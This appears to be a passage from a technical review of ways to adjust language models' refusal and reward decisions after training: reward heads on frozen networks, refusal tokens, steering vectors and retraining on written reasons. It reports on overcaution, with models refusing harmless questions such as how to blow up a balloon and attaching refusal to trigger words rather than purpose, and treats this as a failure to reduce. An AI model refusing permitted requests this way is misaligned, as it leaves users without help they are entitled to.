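Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the two routes most directly in *SparseRM*. They kept a chat model with 9 billion weights frozen and used a public sparse autoencoder to find 256 directions, half from features active more often on preferred answers and half from features active more often on rejected ones. A small network with one hidden layer turned an answer's position along these directions into a score. This method trains only roughly 130,000 weights.

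The researchers compared this small head with four reward models, which they built by training a small set of weights added to the language model. Every model had 1,000 labelled examples for each of three tasks: safety, adversarial safety prompts and truthfulness. The small head was the most accurate on truthfulness and beat most of the others on the two safety tasks, with less than 1% as many trainable weights. When labels are scarce, training a small head on a frozen network can be about as accurate as retraining the network, with far less computation.

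The autoencoder contributed little to this. Accuracy on the three tasks was 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% with the selected directions, and 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% with 256 random directions. A head that read the whole activation matched or slightly beat the selected directions, at 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%. As with the random heads, the information is apparently spread widely enough that almost any reasonable way of reading it works.

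Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalize better to new text. They used each reward model to filter a chat model's own answers for further training. The chat model then scored 79.9% on safety with the selected directions and 78.7% with the whole activation, compared with 78.1% without any reward model. The 1.2-point gap between the two reward models could easily be chance on a test of about 1,000 examples, although the selected directions also gave slightly higher scores on the other two tasks.

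All three tasks used coarse labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The comparison shows that reading such labels from a frozen network takes little compute, but it doesn't show that the network represents finer distinctions someone might want later.

With more labels, retraining the network may work better than training a new head on a frozen one. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) compares frozen and retrained networks as the number of queries to a person grows. For the study's proposed method, which learns features for later reuse, freezing them was consistently better, especially with few queries. For a more ordinary network trained on several tasks at once, freezing and retraining did about equally well at first, and retraining did better as the data increased. The study doesn't deal with kinds of harm, but the pattern is what one would expect, because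 retraining can add information that the frozen network doesn't represent and a new head therefore can't use.

A compromise is to train one network with several heads from the start. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a network with one head for overall preference and others for qualities that people have rated separately. Its analysis assumes that the separate ratings, taken together, rise with the overall preference. This is reasonable for qualities such as correctness and coherence, but less safe for a policy change such as an exception for banks, which reverses the old judgement on the cases it covers.

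Benchmark scores can also fail to predict how well a refined head works in use. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear head on a frozen vision-language network makes a strong reward model, but that heads with similar benchmark scores can specialise in different things. Retraining the reward model on checked outputs from the model it would be used with made it better at choosing captions but worse on the benchmark. For the bank exception, this suggests collecting labels on real requests from banks.

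### Separate controls for kinds of refusal

A chat model has no reward head to replace, so it is harder to make its decision to refuse depend on a particular distinction. With steering, the most obvious method, every direction in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A developer can avoid this problem by building controls over refusal into the model during training.

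Researchers proposed *refusal tokens* for this purpose in 2024. During training, each refusal begins with a special token that names its category. A developer can later make the model refuse more or less often in one category, without retraining it, by raising or lowering the probability of that category's token.

This method makes later changes easy, but only for categories chosen and labelled in advance. The training signal is no longer coarse, so the method doesn't show that a network keeps distinctions it wasn't trained to make.

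In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 3 8B model trained in this way and computed a steering direction for each of its five categories. For each request, their system picks the category whose token has the highest probability under the model. It then steers towards refusal if a linear probe classifies the request as harmful, and away from refusal if the probe classifies it as benign. Mistaken refusals of benign prompts fell from 17.1% to 3.4% on average, and refusals of harmful prompts rose by 14.2 percentage points. Most of the test sets came from benchmarks that weren't used to build the directions or the probe, so the gains carry over to new text.

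It's less clear that the categories produced the improvements. A single harmful-or-benign probe determines which way to steer, and if that probe is accurate, steering along any general refusal direction could help. When Alagharu and colleagues combined all five categories into a single vector, it achieved about 90% of the increase in correct refusals and about 65% of the reduction in mistaken ones that the separate directions did. The comparison is imperfect because they trained the combined vector specifically to increase refusals while leaving benign replies alone, but it suggests that using separate directions added only modestly to the improvements.

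The researchers also describe the five directions as separable, but they had added each category's own token to its prompts before measuring the activations. The directions would differ to some extent just because the tokens differ.

The combined vector also had uneven effects when applied to other models. In the standard chat version of Llama 3 8B, it lowered the rate of mistaken refusals on four of five benign test sets but raised it from 8.4% to 11.2% on XSTest's harmless questions.

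None of this would help with the bank exception. The five categories are the CoCoNot ones from the eleven-way comparison, and only one concerns harm. In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that retraining a model for every new safety policy is too costly. They propose steering vectors for separate categories that make replies safer without forcing a refusal. A control for fraud alone would probably have to act on the model's representation of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found larger differences between categories than just before the reply.

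### Retraining on reasons

Retraining needs finer labels, and a written reason is one of the simplest kinds. *Refuse without Refusal* tests what models learn from the refusal statement and from the rationale in a safety response. For this test, Kim and Kim trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the target responses.

After training on responses that opened with a standard refusal and then gave a reason, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless questions. For example, it wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon. When the training responses gave only the reason, it answered 71%. When the reasons named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, it answered 80%.

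Both models became slightly less safe. On one set of malicious requests, the share that Llama answered rose from 2% to 6% with reasons alone, and the share that Mistral 7B answered rose from 0% to 6%. Average scores on six tests of general ability changed by less than a point in both models.

The fixed opening seems to cause much of the loss on harmless questions, whatever it says. When *Refuse without Refusal* put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama's score on those questions dropped from 71% to 44%. Using fifteen different refusal statements gave 55%, which was better than using a single one but worse than using none. When the target begins the same way for every harm, the model can learn an easy rule, which is to produce that opening whenever it sees alarming words.

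This experiment trained base models from the start, so it did not repair a finished model. It does show that finer targets for the same few hundred requests can change which distinctions the decision depends on. Finer labels also helped the image classifiers retrained on recovered subclasses.

### Side effects on other categories

Kim and Kim also came closest to testing whether retraining on one category disturbs the others. Each of their 256 harmful requests contained one of five words: drug, kill, money, steal or shoot. In each version of the training data, they put the refusal statement back only on the 51 or so responses to requests containing one particular word. Then they asked each model 50 harmless questions per word. The table shows the percentage each model answered.

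| Word whose refusals got the statement | Drug | Kill | Money | Steal | Shoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 82 | 60 | 64 | 88 |
| Drug | 70 | 86 | 42 | 70 | 88 |
| Kill | 80 | 76 | 42 | 64 | 88 |
| Money | 86 | 80 | 36 | 64 | 88 |
| Steal | 86 | 84 | 42 | 52 | 90 |
| Shoot | 80 | 80 | 42 | 64 | 72 |

Each model answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word, so the models had attached refusal to the word and not to the purpose of the request. This is the same failure as in the last columns of the bank example, but in a real network and with the opposite effect. The vocabulary blocks an innocent question instead of letting a scammer through.

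The researchers conclude that performance on the other words stayed comparable. This is roughly true for four of the words, but the score on questions about money fell from 60% to 42% in every model whose statements were attached to a different word. This 18-point drop is larger than the intended effect on drug, kill, steal or shoot. It amounts to only nine of 50 answers, but it is hard to dismiss because it occurred in four separately trained models.

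Side effects like this are hard to predict because all requests share the network's weights. A new head on a frozen network can also have side effects, as the malware request showed, but they are easier to catch. The activations don't change, so a developer can store them for thousands of old requests, apply the new head's weights and see which decisions flip before deploying the head. After retraining the network, the developer has to run every request through it again.

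### Categories that nobody had labelled

Refinement after training is most useful for distinctions that nobody thought of before training. Refusal tokens are not evidence about such cases, since their categories were in the training data. Most of the reward-model comparisons are not either, since they used familiar labels such as safe and unsafe.

The five comparisons for humour or user-friendliness are the closest to a real test. The preference data had no labels for these qualities and the network stayed frozen, yet the new heads worked on other examples from the same benchmark. The heads may work less well on other data. Latent Guard, the harmfulness detector, missed many unsafe texts in an unfamiliar dataset until it had a few examples from that dataset.

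Humour was unlabelled, but the pretraining data included many jokes, as well as text about fraud and firearms. A policy exception can depend on something much less common in ordinary text, such as whether the person asking for a scam message really works for a bank. If the request doesn't contain that information, neither a new head nor a retrained network can recover it.
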